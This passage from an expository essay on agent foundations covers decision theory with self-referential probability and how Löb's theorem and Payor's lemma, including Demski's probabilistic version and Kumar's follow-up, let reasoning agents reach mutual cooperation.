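Suppose the symbol P gives "the agent chooses A" an infinitesimal probability δ and "the agent chooses A, and G is true" probability 0.6δ. The probability of G given A is then 0.6, so the expected payoff of A is 10 × 0.4 = 4. The agent chooses B, so it was correct to believe that it would almost certainly not choose A. Similarly, an agent that is sure it will never adopt a particular successor may believe almost anything about what that successor would do and never find out that it was wrong.

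Fallenstein thought the problem was that the schema is too weak for actions with probability 0, but strengthening it is difficult. If P's information about its own values still held under the assumption that the agent chooses A, then B would still be the better option under that assumption. But an agent that always takes the better option would not have chosen A, so the assumption would lead to a contradiction.

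One known device is to make the agent take any action to which it assigns a probability of exactly 0. There is then a consistent description of a world in which it chooses A, namely one where P('the agent chooses A') = 0. But in that world, P assigns probability 0 to the world itself.

Fallenstein also proposed that the agent calculate each option's expected payoff without conditioning on its own choice. In the example, the probability of G stays at 0.1, the expected payoff of A is 9, and the agent chooses A. The players with reflective oracles choose this way, which is why their choices form a Nash equilibrium. The drawback is that such players always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even against an exact copy of themselves. In that game, each of the two players does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

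### Payor's lemma

Programs that can read each other's code can do better than that. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (March 2026) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose FairBot plays against a copy of itself, and let x be the sentence "both cooperate". If x is provable, both programs cooperate, so "if x is provable, then x" is a theorem. By Löb's theorem, x is also a theorem, so both programs cooperate.

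Löb's theorem is useful here, but the method is fragile. *Comparing Payor & Löb* notes that it can fail when one player reasons in PA and the other in a slightly stronger theory, even if each gives a high probability to both theories being sound. The argument also doesn't carry over to players who act on high probability instead of proof, because the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false.

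Another route uses Payor's lemma, which states that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x, where □ means "T proves". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Andrew Critch explains it with a group of people, where x is "everyone in the group cooperates". □x means that the group verifies that it will cooperate, and □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in that it does cooperate if it verifies that it will. By the lemma, if verifying this trustworthiness is enough to make everyone cooperate, then everyone cooperates. In an earlier post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this route to cooperation, against about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

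Demski proposed a probabilistic version in March 2023. Choose a number c strictly between 0 and 1, and let B(s) mean P('s') > c. Demski assumes two rules:

- if T proves a, then T proves P('a') = 1;
- if T proves a → b, then T proves P('a') ≤ P('b').

The first rule implies that if T proves s, it proves B(s), which logicians call necessitation. The second implies that if T proves a → b, it proves B(a) → B(b), which Demski calls weak distributivity. The lemma now states that if T proves B(B(x) → x) → x, then T proves x. The proof takes six steps, each of which T proves:

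1. x → (B(x) → x). This is a tautology.
2. B(x) → B(B(x) → x), from step 1 by weak distributivity.
3. B(B(x) → x) → x, by assumption.
4. B(x) → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. B(B(x) → x), from step 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from steps 3 and 5.

Löb's proof combines an uncertain implication with an uncertain premise, which lowers a guarantee of 0.9 to 0.8, or in general c to 2c − 1. In step 2 here, the implication is a tautology, so only the premise is uncertain. B(x) → x is therefore at least as probable as x, and the threshold stays at c throughout. This proof also does not need the step from B(x) to B(B(x)), for which Löb's proof requires exact self-knowledge.

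### Does any sensible assignment obey the rules?

Demski's two rules are consistent, since an assignment can satisfy them by giving every sentence probability 1. To exclude this assignment, he suggested two more rules: refutable sentences get probability 0, and P('a') + P('b') = P('a∧b') + P('a∨b'). He left open whether all four are consistent together. They appear to be, because the system RKf of Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, described earlier, contains or implies all four and has an interpretation over the ordinary whole numbers.

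Kumar (2023) argued in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that the lemma holds for assignments that obey the 2013 schema. Kumar assumed that P gives a sentence probability 1 if and only if T proves it. Demski objected in a comment that this assumption is false, because the liar sentence with threshold 1 has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused", but stood by some of its core intuitions.

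Replacing "T proves" with "P is certain of" throughout partly rescues the lemma. This follows from the earlier results and is not Kumar's argument. Necessitation then follows from the schema. The proof uses weak distributivity only for the tautology in step 1, and P is certain of that instance if it is certain of its own coherence. Assignments that are certain of their own coherence exist, so the six steps work for them.

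The lemma can fail for other assignments that obey the schema. Let x be equivalent to B(B(x) → x), which makes the premise of the lemma certain. We can run the fixed-point proof with P(x) and P(B(x) → x) both held at exactly c. Then, in the theories where x is false, P('x') is infinitesimally above c but P('B(x) → x') is not, even though x implies B(x) → x. If P were certain of its own coherence, it could not give such theories any weight.

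In the favourable case, the agents all cooperate. Suppose each one cooperates if P gives B(x) → x a probability above c. By step 4, P gives it probability 1, so the condition is met. The agents can also have different thresholds. Kumar shows that a group with thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 can use the highest, 0.9, as c. Although he introduces a separate probability function for each agent, his proof uses only one. It would need a further argument to cover agents that reason with different functions, as an agent and its successor might.

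A reader of Kumar's post extended the lemma to agents that do not always cooperate when their condition is met. If P assigns each of three agents a probability above 0.9 of cooperating, it must assign a probability above 0.7 to all three cooperating. With that weaker target in place of x, the same proof shows that P('everyone cooperates') > 0.7. Demski pointed out that this is a conclusion about P's estimate, not a proof that the agents cooperate. It therefore gives a reason to expect cooperation only if P's estimates are good.

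The overview page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still says the probabilistic version might work out. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski looked for a general decision procedure based on it that would not need a ready-made definition of "cooperate". An agent using Löb's theorem looks for a good outcome x and arranges for belief in x to make x true, whereas an agent using Payor's lemma would arrange for trust about x to make x true. The two procedures are closely related for provability, but this link depends on Löb's theorem and does not hold for probabilities. Demski had not found a procedure for the probabilistic case.

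A comment under that post adds that x has to be worth bringing about. An agent that makes x true whenever it believes x will also cause any disaster it expects, so it has to judge an outcome before letting its beliefs cause that outcome.
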